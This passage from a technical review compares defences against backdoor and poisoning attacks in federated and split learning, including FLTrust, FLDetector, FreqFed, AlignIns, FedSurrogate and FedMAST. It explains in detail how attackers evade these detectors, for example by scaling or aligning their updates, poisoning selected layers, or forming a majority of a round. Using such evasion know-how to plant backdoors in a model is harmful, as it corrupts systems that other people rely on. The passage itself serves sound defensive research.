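FLAME's clipping step uses another baseline, the last shared model, which every client starts from. Clipping keeps each client's model within a fixed distance of this baseline, on the assumption that the shared model is sound and that one round of honest training changes it by only a limited amount. This limits the damage a malicious client can do, but doesn't identify which clients are malicious.

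The limit is hard to choose because honest updates shrink during training, so a limit that was right at first becomes too high. Suppose the limit is 1, honest updates have shrunk to a norm of 0.1, and one client in ten is malicious. That client can send an update with a norm of 1, which is more than the other nine combined. Using the median norm of all the updates as the limit would restrict the malicious update to 0.1, but its safety depends on most clients being honest.

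A server can also compare the direction of each client's update with that of the shared model. CosDefense, the method in *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, computes the cosine similarity between the last layer of the shared model and the last layer of each client's update. It labels a client as malicious if its score is much higher than average.

Both methods become unreliable once the shared model contains a backdoor. A malicious client then needs to change the weights very little, while an honest client whose data contradict the backdoor has to change them a lot. Clipping shrinks the honest client's correction and leaves the malicious update unchanged.

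### The client's own past

If uneven data make clients hard to compare with each other, a server can compare each client with itself. FLDetector, from Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, predicts what a client should send next. It treats each update as a gradient, $g_i^t$, and makes the prediction

$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The matrix $\hat{H}^t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights change. Suppose a model has one weight, a client's last gradient was 0.30, the shared weight has since moved by −0.10, and the estimated Hessian is 2. The predicted gradient is 0.30 + 2 × (−0.10) = 0.10. A client that sends 0.12 has an error of 0.02, and a client that sends −0.20 has an error of 0.30.

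Each client has a different true Hessian, which depends on its data. To save computation, the server estimates one Hessian for all clients from the shared weights and combined updates of the last ten rounds. It then divides each client's error by the sum of all clients' errors and averages the result over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. The server uses a statistical test to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the one with the higher scores and restarts training.

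With 28% of clients malicious, FLDetector found every attacker on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, but also rejected 0–20% of the honest clients. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues combined it with a server that takes the median of the clients' values for each weight. This cut the success rates of three kinds of backdoor attack from 91–95% to about 2%. The median was necessary. In one test with plain averaging on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FLDetector caught 25 of the 28 attackers, but the remaining three kept the attack success rate at 99.6%.

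Zhang and colleagues reason that an attacker's successive updates are inconsistent because the attacker crafts them instead of following the training algorithm. But a client that runs the normal algorithm on poisoned data has its own Hessian and its own consistent sequence of gradients, so the prediction formula can fit its updates as well as any other client's. The prediction fails when the client scales up its updates. If the client in the example multiplied its updates by 100, it would send 30 and then 12, while the server would predict 29.8. Two of the three backdoor attacks in these tests scaled up their updates.

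The comparisons in the same paper support this reading. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, a simplified version that used only norms classified 96% of clients correctly under a scaling attack, compared with 88% for FLDetector. The prediction helped when the attack kept its updates within an ordinary range. In that case, the norm version classified 33% of clients correctly and FLDetector 80%, though FLDetector missed 36% of the attackers. Zhang and colleagues prove that malicious clients have higher expected scores, but only for evenly divided data and attackers who reverse their updates, which is not a backdoor attack.

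*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that in many cases FLDetector could not identify the attackers accurately, and attributed this to uneven data. FLDetector's use of one Hessian for all clients may be part of the reason. *FedRecover* (2022) tried the same approach for a different task, repairing a poisoned model, and the repaired model sometimes did little better than guessing.

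*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports detection scores from 0.62 to 1.00 for FLDetector, depending on the attack and on how many clients took part in each round. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that every client takes part in every round, which makes the previous update available for each prediction. Under one attack, the score was 0.96 with full participation and 0.75 to 0.77 with partial participation. Participation made less difference under most of the other attacks.

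Other detectors use past models differently. *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, describes FLANDERS, which treats the models that clients send in successive rounds as a time series and looks for anomalies in it. SafeSplit, the split-learning monitor, compares the backbone with a window of its past versions.

### A trusted update

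A server with clean data can do some honest training itself. In the method of *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small dataset, by default 100 examples, and trains the current shared model on it each round. The result is a trusted update, $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is its cosine similarity to that update, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

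The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i$$

The rescaling removes any advantage an attacker gains from a long update. It also lengthens short updates, on the theory that these are more likely to come from honest clients.

If the trusted update in the two-weight example is (1.0, 0.2), then A, B and C have trust scores of 0.98 or more. D, the honest client with unusual data, gets 0.50. The malicious E gets 0.90, and its share of the average is 21%, slightly more than the 20% it would have if all five clients counted equally. FLTrust excludes only updates that point away from the trusted one, and a client that trains mostly on ordinary examples will rarely send such an update.

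In its original tests, with 20% of clients malicious, *FLTrust* reports a backdoor success rate of at most 2% on MNIST, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and phone sensor data. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging. Krum reduced this to 7%, but its main-task error was 54% even without an attack, compared with 18% for FLTrust. All the backdoor tests used one kind of attack, which multiplied the malicious updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that multiplication.

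FLTrust has done much worse in recent tests. In *FedBAP*'s nine results for FLTrust, the backdoor success rate was 8% once and at least 64% in the other eight, including three at 100%. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tested FLTrust on intrusion detection, in which a model classifies network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. Two of the ten clients were malicious, and the server had at least 1,024 clean examples. On one dataset, a strong trigger succeeded 93% of the time with FLTrust and 95% without any defence. On another, it almost always succeeded under every defence tested. On a third, FLTrust reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 59%.

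The attack's success in these tests depended heavily on the strength of the trigger, a number added to several features of the traffic data. When Tusar and Sazid added 0.5, the attack success rate was 40% without a defence and 23% with FLTrust. When they added 2 or more, it was close to 100% either way. This is probably because, in a linear layer, a trigger four times as large needs only a quarter of the weight change to have the same effect. Strong triggers may therefore be harder to detect in the update, though easier to detect in the input.

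FLTrust still helped against the attackers' attempts to also damage the model in general. On the first dataset, it raised the main classification score (macro-F1, which counts every class equally) from 0.30 to 0.63.

Researchers disagree about whether a server should hold clean data at all. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that the server has such data, and say the assumption contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. The earlier *FLTrust* argues that the server can collect its own examples without touching client data, as Google did when it had employees type on its phone keyboard. This works for typing or digits but is harder in medicine, where the server would need to get patients' records from somewhere. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning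 Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) build their reference model from a public dataset, which solves the privacy problem, but the public data may not match the clients' data.

That match is the central assumption. *FLTrust*'s mathematical guarantee holds for any number of attackers, but only if the clean dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution and the loss function has a single lowest point. Neural networks' loss functions don't. In experiments, the method tolerates a clean dataset that differs somewhat from the clients' data. But 100 examples can't include every rare disease, and a clinic that sees a missing one may get a trust score like D's, or zero.

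### A learned model of normal updates

The last approach is to train a second network to recognise normal weights. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal examples reconstructs similar ones well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can measure abnormality.

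Li and colleagues trained theirs on client weights that the server had collected earlier. To keep it small, they gave it 3,000 weights drawn at random from the last convolutional layer. If $E_k$ is the squared reconstruction error for client $k$, the anomaly score and the client's share of the average are

$$A_k = \frac{1 + E_k}{1 + \min_j E_j}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-2}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-2}}$$

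Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. Their scores are 1, 1 and 4, and the third client's share falls from a third to 3%. But the formula is sensitive to the scale of the errors. With errors of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, the third client's error is still ten times the others', but its score is only 1.009 and it keeps almost its full share.

A second version excludes every client whose score is above the average. This avoids the problem with scale, but unless all the scores are equal, it excludes at least one client in every round, even when every client is honest.

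In the 2019 tests, 30% of the clients in each round were abnormal. They flipped the signs of their weights, added noise, or trained in the wrong direction. The version that excludes clients did almost as well as plain averaging did with no attackers. Under sign flipping, the autoencoder approach beat the best older method by at least 10% in accuracy. These attacks all damage the model openly, and the tests included no backdoors.

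*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to targeted attacks. This later version is a variational autoencoder trained on updates that the server simulates from clean data. Zhang and colleagues compared FLDetector with it, and gave it an advantage by letting the clean data match the clients' combined training data. It found every attacker in some tests on MNIST, but with plain averaging on FEMNIST it missed 99% of those who scaled up their updates. That is surprising because such attacks are conspicuous, and a simple norm check missed only 29%. The result may be partly due to how Zhang and colleagues set up a competitor's method. No backdoor test of either autoencoder seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

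### How a baseline goes bad

A baseline that is sound at first can later become unsound. When the other clients are the baseline, this happens as soon as attackers become the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with between 25% and 60% of clients malicious. It worked when fewer than half were malicious, accepted every client at exactly half, and averaged mostly poisoned models above half.

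Honest clients must be the majority in every round, not just among all registered clients. Nguyen and colleagues also tested rounds of varying size, with 25 attackers among 100 clients. But they drew at least 60 clients each time, so attackers could never make up more than 42% of a round. If the server drew only ten clients at random, at least half of them would be attackers in about 7% of rounds. Small rounds are common in practice because they reduce communication.

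Poisoned data can also reach most clients even when most are honest. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses poisoned examples scattered across many participants' data, and notes that FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLAME address only deliberately malicious clients. If honest clients have unknowingly collected the same poisoned text from the web, the backdoor is part of what looks normal to the server. FLANDERS, which Gabrielli and colleagues designed for cases where attackers far outnumber honest clients, looks at changes over time instead of relying on a majority.

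Relying on past updates creates a different problem, because an early attack can contaminate the history. FLDetector's Hessian comes from combined updates that may include malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues found that detection was more accurate when the server combined updates by Krum or the median rather than by plain averaging, and they suggest that the cleaner history explains this. By default, FLDetector also waits until round 50 to check anyone, because early training is unstable, so an attacker is free to act until then. Restarting training after a detection is a reasonable answer because it discards the contaminated rounds along with the model, but it helps only if FLDetector eventually detects something.

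Detection also depends on how much of a client's history the server uses. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attackers were active for 50 rounds and then inactive for 50. Their suspicion scores rose quickly during each attack and fell back to about the honest level afterwards, so a server that checked only in the inactive periods would have found nothing. FoolsGold instead keeps each client's full history, so a long honest record dilutes whatever the client does later.

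Even a trusted update doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the shared model. Clean data contain no triggers, so training on them gives little sign of the problem, and a client that merely maintains the backdoor can get a high trust score.

Normal behaviour also drifts without any attack, as updates shrink and the weights move away from those on which the server trained an autoencoder. Most of these detectors compensate by using relative measurements. FLAME uses the median norm, FLDetector divides by the sum of all errors, and the autoencoder method compares errors with the lowest in the round. This keeps the scale right but makes each client's score depend on the others again. FLTrust recomputes its baseline from the current model every round, so the baseline stays up to date. Late in training, though, the useful part of each update shrinks relative to random variation, so even honest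 clients' updates may agree less and less with a baseline computed from 100 examples.

| Baseline | Example | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest updates in the round | Krum | Honest updates are close together, and the server knows the maximum number of attackers | Uneven data, or a malicious update near the honest ones |
| Largest cluster in the round | FLAME's first step | More than half of the round's clients are honest and point in similar directions | A malicious majority, or poisoned models that blend in |
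| Dissimilarity between clients | FoolsGold | Attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do | A single attacker, or honest clients with similar data |
| Distance from the last shared model | FLAME's clipping | The last model is clean, and honest training moves it only a limited distance | A backdoor already in the model, or a fixed limit that becomes too generous |
| The client's earlier updates | FLDetector | Honest updates are predictable and malicious ones are not | Consistent training on poisoned data, uneven data, or a contaminated history |
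| An update from clean data | FLTrust | The clean data resemble the clients' data, and malicious updates point elsewhere | Rare honest data, or a backdoor that needs only a small change in direction |
| A learned model of normal weights | The 2019 autoencoder | Past weights were clean and resemble future ones | Drift during training, contaminated training data, or malicious weights that look ordinary |

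## How do federated detectors turn several signs into a verdict?

No single measurement exposes every malicious update, so most recent detectors combine several into one decision about each client. Their designers expect an attacker who hides one sign to either produce another or weaken the backdoor.

*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) argues that combining several measurements makes a detector harder to evade. A malicious client already has to keep main-task accuracy high and make the backdoor work, and each test it wants to pass adds another training aim. When the measurements affect each other, improving one can make another worse, so the client can't satisfy them all. Krauß and Dmitrienko found that an attacker who adapts to several measurements at once could get past all nine earlier defences they tested. Their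 own detector, MESAS, checks each update on six measurements in turn, and it consistently caught such attackers in tests with nine backdoors and three datasets.

The argument that a backdoor must disturb at least one of the detector's measurements is plausible, but it isn't a proof. A network has hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, so even a few dozen measurements leave an attacker a lot of freedom, and only tests can show whether the argument holds.

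### Any, most or all

A detector with several tests also needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose three tests each flag 80% of malicious updates and 5% of honest ones, and their errors are independent.

| The server rejects a client if | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| any test flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| at least two tests flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
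| all three tests flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Real tests are seldom independent. If all three measure nearly the same thing, they will be right or wrong together, so a vote among them adds little to the result of any one test.

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) combines two tests. One flags clients whose final-layer updates are too similar to each other, as FoolsGold does, and the other flags clients whose updates are inconsistent with their own past. According to the paper's text, the server removes clients that both tests flag, but the published algorithm removes clients that either test flags. With tests as accurate as those in the example, requiring both flags would catch 64% of malicious updates and reject 0.25% of honest ones, while requiring only one would catch 96% and reject almost 10%.

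### FreqFed: low frequencies

FreqFed makes a single comparison between clients, but it uses thousands of numbers from each. The server handles a round in four steps:

1. It applies the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform to each client's new weights.
2. It keeps only the low-frequency coefficients, those whose row and column numbers add up to no more than half the matrix's width. In a 100 × 100 matrix, that leaves 1,326 of 10,000.
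3. It computes the cosine distance between every two clients' remaining coefficients.
4. It clusters the clients with HDBSCAN, averages the models in the largest cluster and discards the others.

Apart from its transform, FreqFed is much like FLAME's clustering step. The transform alone would not affect the clustering, because in its standard form it preserves the angle between any two vectors. The difference must therefore come from discarding the high frequencies, which smooths the weights before they are compared. FreqFed also lacks FLAME's clipping and noise, which limit the damage if the clustering goes wrong.

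Fereidooni and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious, FreqFed reduced the success rate of an attack that constrains its training to avoid detection from 100% to 0%. Main-task accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.1% when there was no attack. The success rate of a distributed attack, in which each malicious client plants part of the trigger, fell from 93.8% to 0.4%, the same as in a clean model. FreqFed also reduced attack success to zero in word prediction, speaker verification, network traffic and graph classification, as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious.

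The tests against attackers who know the method are less conclusive. FreqFed still stopped the backdoor completely when the attacker's training penalised any low-frequency difference from an honest model. Fereidooni and colleagues also tried to confine a backdoor to the high frequencies, which FreqFed ignores. That backdoor had a success rate of 0% even without a defence, so the experiment didn't test the detector, though it suggests that a backdoor is hard to build from high frequencies alone.

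In Fereidooni and colleagues' main comparison, FreqFed cut attack success to zero on all three datasets, as did FLAME, FoolsGold and DeepSight, which inspects how each client's model behaves. They nevertheless write that FreqFed was the only defence effective on all three. FreqFed's advantage was in main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 86.5%, against 85.6% for FLAME, 83.9% for DeepSight and 77.6% for FoolsGold.

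### AlignIns: direction and signs

AlignIns, the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines a measurement of the whole update with one of its largest parts. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the last shared model. It also computes the client's sign agreement with the majority on the 30% of weights that the client changed most. It then expresses both as distances from the round's median:

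$$\lambda_i = \frac{x_i - \operatorname{med}(x)}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_i$ is client $i$'s value and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the clients' values. The server rejects a client if either score is above 1 or below −1. Finally, it clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

The limits apply in both directions, so a client can also look suspicious for agreeing too closely with the majority. In one test, the attackers matched the signs of their updates exactly to the majority's. Their perfect sign agreement of 1 stood out, and attack success on CIFAR-10 was only 1.8%.

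*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same sequence of direction check, sign check and median-based score. It uses a relative score because the range of values varies a lot between rounds, so a fixed threshold might let every client pass.

In Xu and colleagues' main tests on uneven data, four of 20 clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 1.8% over three kinds of attack, compared with 54% under plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it averaged 0.6% instead of 99%. They also measured what each part of AlignIns contributes, using one attack on CIFAR-10:

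| Parts in use | Attack success, evenly divided data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Direction only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both, plus clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

This is direct evidence that combining signs helps when data are uneven. But the backdoor still succeeded almost half the time when both signs were used together. The rest of the improvement came from clipping, which doesn't detect attackers.

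The same experiments suggest that the result depends on the settings. Without clipping, attack success was 47%, 78% and 62% when sign agreement was measured on the largest 30%, 50% and 70% of changes, respectively. Xu and colleagues take this as support for concentrating on the most important weights, but the figures don't rise steadily and may partly reflect chance. Under another attack, tightening the direction limit from 1 to 0.5 raised attack success from 2% to 64%.

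A limit of 1 is also strict. If honest clients' values follow a bell curve, about 32% of them lie more than one standard deviation from the middle. Two independent tests with this limit would reject 53% of honest clients. Subramanian and colleagues compared FedMAST with AlignIns and found that AlignIns rejected 52–65% of honest updates over 200 rounds.

Other researchers have found AlignIns much less effective. *FedSurrogate* tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same number of clients, share of attackers and degree of unevenness as Xu and colleagues. Attack success was 1% for a distributed attack but 88% and 93% for two others. AlignIns rejected about a third of the malicious clients and about 41% of the honest ones, which is worse than choosing at random. But in the paper's CIFAR-100 tests, it kept attack success at about 0.2%. The *FedSurrogate* tests used a larger network and trained malicious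 clients longer than honest ones, which may be enough to change the outcome.

### FedSurrogate: the layers where clients disagree

FedSurrogate, from May 2026, looks for the layers most likely to contain a backdoor and checks those. It also tries to correct its own mistakes before it acts on them:

1. For each layer, the server computes the average cosine distance between the clients' updates. It selects the five layers with the highest averages as the critical layers.
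2. It clusters the clients by their updates to these layers. The largest cluster, which must contain more than half the clients, is provisionally trusted, and everyone else is a suspect.
3. It gives every client an alignment score, which compares the client's deviation from the average weights with the direction of the average update. This score uses a fixed set of middle and late layers and accumulates over rounds. The server moves trusted clients with outlying scores to the suspects and returns some suspects to the trusted group.
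4. For each remaining suspect, it finds the most similar trusted client and copies that client's critical layers into the suspect's model.
5. It averages all the models. Clients that it trusted throughout have a weight of 1, rescued suspects 0.7, and clients with replaced layers 0.3.

For example, if the server trusts 12 of 20 clients, rescues four and replaces the critical layers of four, their weights in the average add up to 12 + 2.8 + 1.2 = 16. The last four clients then contribute 7.5% of the average instead of 20%. Both honest and malicious clients in this group still have some influence through their other layers, so the method relies on correctly identifying the layers that contain the backdoor.

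*FedSurrogate* explains its alignment score in a way that contradicts its algorithm. According to the explanation, honest clients score high and malicious ones low, but the algorithm demotes trusted clients with unusually high scores and clears suspects with low ones. The algorithm evidently works in the tests, possibly because malicious clients made five passes over their data in each round and honest clients only two, so the malicious clients' models may have moved further in the common direction. In that case, the score would partly detect extra training.

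FedSurrogate's main tests had 20 clients, four of them malicious, and uneven data. Average attack success was 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% or less on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-100. The server caught at least 98.8% of the malicious clients and rejected between 1% and 9% of the honest ones, while FLAME rejected about 32%. Rejecting fewer honest clients helped the model. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7% with FedSurrogate, 83.3% with FLAME and 90.1% under plain averaging.

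FedSurrogate's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4% under an attack that poisons only the layers a backdoor needs, although attack success was only 1.1%. FedSurrogate also became much less effective before attackers were in the majority. Attack success stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

### What FedMAST measures

FedMAST, which Subramanian and colleagues published in September 2026, goes furthest in combining signs. For each update, the server computes 22 structural features in five families:

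- The size of the update and its distance from other updates.
- Its direction compared with the other clients and with past updates.
- How the change is distributed among layers.
- The concentration of singular values in the final layer, and the shape of the distribution of changes in earlier layers.
- The consistency of individual layers with the rest of the round.

These features have different units, so the server converts each one to a robust z-score. It finds the median of feature $k$ among the round's clients and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the clients' distances from that value:

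$$z_{i,k} = \frac{x_{i,k} - \operatorname{med}(x_k)}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{MAD}(x_k)}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when values follow a bell curve, but an extreme value hardly affects the denominator. In the earlier two-weight example, the five clients' norms were 1.00, 0.92, 1.10, 0.95 and 3.00. Their median is 1.00 and the MAD is 0.08, so the malicious client's robust z-score is 2.00 / 0.119 = 16.9. An ordinary z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation, would be only 2.0, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. With ten clients, as in FedMAST's rounds, an ordinary z-score can't exceed 3 however extreme the update is.

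The server computes three summary scores for each client from the 22 z-scores. For the round score, it averages the two largest deviations in each of the five feature families and takes the highest average. One odd measurement therefore raises the score less than two in the same family would.

The paired score uses four pairs of features that Subramanian and colleagues chose in advance. One pair is the update's distance from past updates and the size of its change in a late layer. Another is the update's agreement with the round's average direction and the spectral entropy of its final layer. The server combines the two z-scores in each pair and keeps the highest result:

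$$\max_{(a,b)} \sqrt{z_{i,a}^2 + z_{i,b}^2}$$

The "squeeze-pair coherence" score is based on the idea that hiding one feature of a pair will disturb the other. It measures how unusual the pair is, which is a weaker test than the name suggests. Two moderate deviations of 2.5 give a combined score of 3.5, but so does a single deviation of 3.5, so the formula doesn't check whether the two features are consistent with each other. When Subramanian and colleagues removed this score, recall under one attack fell from 99% to 92%, and attack success rose only from 1.5% to 1.8% over the attack window.

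The historical score compares a client's features with those of updates the server accepted in earlier rounds. It uses the same kind of robust scaling, but takes the medians and deviations from this history instead of the current round. A group of attackers can shift the median of a ten-client round much more easily than the median of a long, clean history.

### Drift over many rounds

A client that aligns its updates with honest ones may look normal on all three scores. FedMAST therefore has another measurement, signed spectral drift, which looks for small deviations that persist. In three of the network's stages, the server measures the top singular value's share and the spectral entropy of each update. It standardises these six values and combines them:

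$$s_{i,t} = \bar{z}_{\text{entropy}} - \bar{z}_{\text{top share}}$$

The score $s_{i,t}$ is positive when client $i$'s singular values are more evenly spread than other clients'. Each time the client takes part, the server updates a running average of its scores, $D_i \leftarrow 0.7\,D_i + 0.3\,s_{i,t}$, which starts at the client's first score.

Keeping the sign lets random deviations cancel. Suppose a malicious client scores +1 every time, while an honest client alternates between +1 and −1. After five appearances, the malicious client's running score is still 1, but the honest client's is 0.37. If the server ignored the sign, both would have a running score of 1.

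The server starts using this score after a client's fifth appearance. It flags clients above the 85th percentile if their running score is also above 0.5. When ten of 100 clients are sampled at random in each round, a client makes its fifth appearance after about 50 rounds on average. FedMAST also needs stable pseudonyms so that the server can recognise returning clients. An attacker who keeps joining under new names would never build up a running score, and Subramanian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

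### The vote and the suspicious round

The server sets a separate threshold for each summary score, equal to the median of the clients' scores plus three times their scaled median absolute deviation. It recalculates the historical threshold without the most extreme values. The server normally rejects a client if at least two of the three scores exceed their thresholds, but a flag for spectral drift is enough on its own.

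The server then asks whether the round as a whole looks plausible. It treats a round as suspicious if any of the following is true:

- The clients split into two groups, one of them at least 1.5 times as far from the historical record as the other.
- The vote would leave fewer than five clients.
- The accepted clients are much further from the historical record than the rejected ones, which suggests that the vote picked the wrong side.
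- The accepted clients' average change is distributed among the layers very differently from before.
- Any client has a flag for spectral drift.

If the clients in a round split into two groups, the server generally keeps the group closer to the record. If it seems to have accepted the wrong clients, it selects again by distance from the record. If too few clients remain, it can readmit the least suspicious clients rejected by vote, but not any with a spectral flag.

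In a suspicious round, the server also replaces the average with the coordinate median, the middle value for each weight. If five clients change a weight by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the average is 0.116 and the median is 0.02. If fewer than three clients remain, the server keeps the old model. It adds nothing from a suspicious round to the historical record, so a detected attack can't contaminate the baseline.

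### How well FedMAST worked

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds with 100 clients, ten in each round. The model was a small image classifier with 270,000 weights, and the data were moderately uneven. In the table, attack success is averaged over the last 100 rounds, while the rates of accepted and rejected updates cover all 200. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest fifth of the clients' values for each weight and averages the rest.

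| Attack and how it hides | Malicious clients per round | Attack success, FedMAST | Attack success, compared defences | Malicious updates FedMAST accepted | Honest updates FedMAST rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale: limits how unusual the update looks | 1 | 2.6% | Trimmed mean 86% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin: uses weights that honest clients seldom change | 1 | 1.1% | Trimmed mean 94% | 0% | 10.4% |
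| BC-Layers: poisons only a few layers | 1 | 1.0% | Multi-Krum 100% | 0% | 15.4% |
| LGA: aligns each layer with honest updates | 3 | 1.6% | AlignIns 100%, FLAME 95% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| DBA: divides the trigger among clients | 4 | 0.9% | AlignIns 90%, FLAME 90% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed: coordinates clients with different roles | 3 | 1.2% | AlignIns 99%, FLAME 85% | 0% | 9.8% |

FedMAST kept attack success between about 1% and 3% in the final 100 rounds, compared with 85–100% under the other defences tested. Over all 200 rounds, attack success under FedMAST averaged 1.5% across the six attacks. However, Subramanian and colleagues tested only one or two other defences against each attack, chosen to suit that attack, and did not include FreqFed or FedSurrogate.

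The strongest support for combining indicators comes from LGA, an attack that the three voting scores almost entirely missed and only spectral drift detected. Removing spectral drift cut recall over the attack window from 99.67% to 29.63% and raised attack success from 1.2% to 24%. Adding the spectral features to the general bank, which discards their sign, left recall at only 24%. A version that ignored the sign and treated each round separately reached 35%. Both the sign and the accumulation over rounds therefore seem to matter.

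The full version's recall under LGA was 99.67% here, but 92.3% over the 200 rounds of the main run. The ablated versions may also have been measured over a different window from the full one. Their recall figures all fit a total of 243 malicious updates, which is what three attackers per round would send between rounds 20 and 100, but 99.67% doesn't fit that total. Still, the drop in recall is much too large for a difference in windows to explain.

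The three voting scores all start from the same 22 features, so they are less independent than a two-of-three vote suggests. Each score flagged at least 99.5% of the malicious updates under the Neurotoxin, BC-Layers and 3DFed attacks, and all three failed under LGA. The vote may be more useful for protecting honest clients from being flagged. Under the DBA attack, removing the historical score left recall at 100% but raised the false positive rate from 0% to 9.1% over the attack window.

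The coordinate median's contribution is harder to judge because the ablation doesn't include a version without it. The server used the median in 56–100% of the rounds with active attackers. Where FedMAST accepted no malicious updates, rejection alone must have kept the backdoor out. Under LGA, FedMAST accepted some malicious updates and the server used the median in 98% of the attack rounds, so the median may have helped keep the backdoor out.

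Subramanian and colleagues also built an attack against FedMAST, called CovertLayers, designed to hide the size, direction and layer pattern of its updates. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, and attack success was 0.95% over the last 100 rounds, or 1.53% over all 200. But the three voting scores flagged almost all of these updates, so the attack didn't evade the measurements it was meant to defeat very well. LGA, which wasn't designed against FedMAST, evaded these scores much better.

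The defence weakened gradually as the number of attackers per round increased. In a separate test with LGA, attack success was about 1% with one or two malicious clients among ten, 3% with three and 8% with five. In the run with five, it had reached 14% by the last round.

### A clean start

The main results depend on the server having a trustworthy record from the start. Before each run, the server loaded statistics from 50 rounds of training without attackers, and it didn't change them afterwards. This avoids a contaminated history, but a real operator would have to know that 50 rounds had been free of attacks.

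Subramanian and colleagues ran the constrain-and-scale attack from the first round, before the server had this record. The server accepted the malicious updates during its two warm-up rounds, and attack success was 19.9% and then 20.5%. From round three onwards, it rejected all 98 malicious updates. The recovery was quick, but each round had only one attacker, and the three voting scores detect this attack well anyway. LGA would be a harder test because the server detects it mainly through spectral drift, which needs five appearances. In their LGA tests, removing the history components lowered recall to 67% and raised attack success to 5.7% over the attack window.

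The model also seems to have been well trained before the main runs began. Main-task accuracy across the six attacks averaged 94.8% over all 200 rounds, slightly above the 94.6% average over the last 100. A network with random weights would start at about 10% accuracy, which would lower the 200-round average. If the model was already well trained, the main tests cover late training, when honest updates are usually small, and provide little evidence about the early rounds.

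### The same few honest clients

FedMAST wrongly rejects some honest clients far more often than others. Across the six experiments, the server rejected 13.5% of honest updates, but the rate was 69.2% for updates trained on five clients' datasets. These five datasets accounted for 6.5% of honest updates and a third of all wrongful rejections.

In an LGA test with more uneven data, the server rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the others 19% of the time. An unusual mix of classes doesn't seem to be the reason, because the most common class made up 43% of these five clients' data on average, compared with 46% for all clients. Something else about their data must make their updates resemble an attack. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector for each client. Main-task accuracy fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% in the final round, so an operator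 who watched only that number would not notice that the model was learning very little from these five clients.

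## How can weights be monitored when clients train one after another?

The federated detectors described so far compare clients that began the round with the same weights. In U-shaped split learning, clients take turns, each continuing from the head, backbone and tail that the previous client left. A server that monitors the backbone therefore can't simply compare clients. SafeSplit, the monitor by Rieger and colleagues, keeps recent versions of the backbone, compares the changes between them, and returns to an earlier version if the newest looks suspicious.

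### Why federated detectors don't transfer

Training on the same data can move a weight in opposite directions, depending on where the weight starts. Suppose the best value of a weight for some dataset is 1.0, and one turn of training moves the weight halfway to that value. A client that starts at 0.8 moves the weight to 0.9, and a client that starts at 1.2 moves it to 1.1. Their updates, +0.1 and −0.1, have a cosine similarity of −1 even though the clients have identical data. Updates are even harder to compare in real networks, because the loss function has many low points and training from different starting points can lead to different ones.

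A poisoned turn also affects every client that trains after it. In federated learning, a malicious client with a tenth of the data contributes a tenth of the average, whereas in split learning the next client inherits the whole malicious update. If the third of ten clients plants a backdoor, the remaining seven start from a poisoned model, at least until honest training weakens the backdoor. If the server checked only at the end of the round, it would have to discard the third client's turn and the seven that followed.

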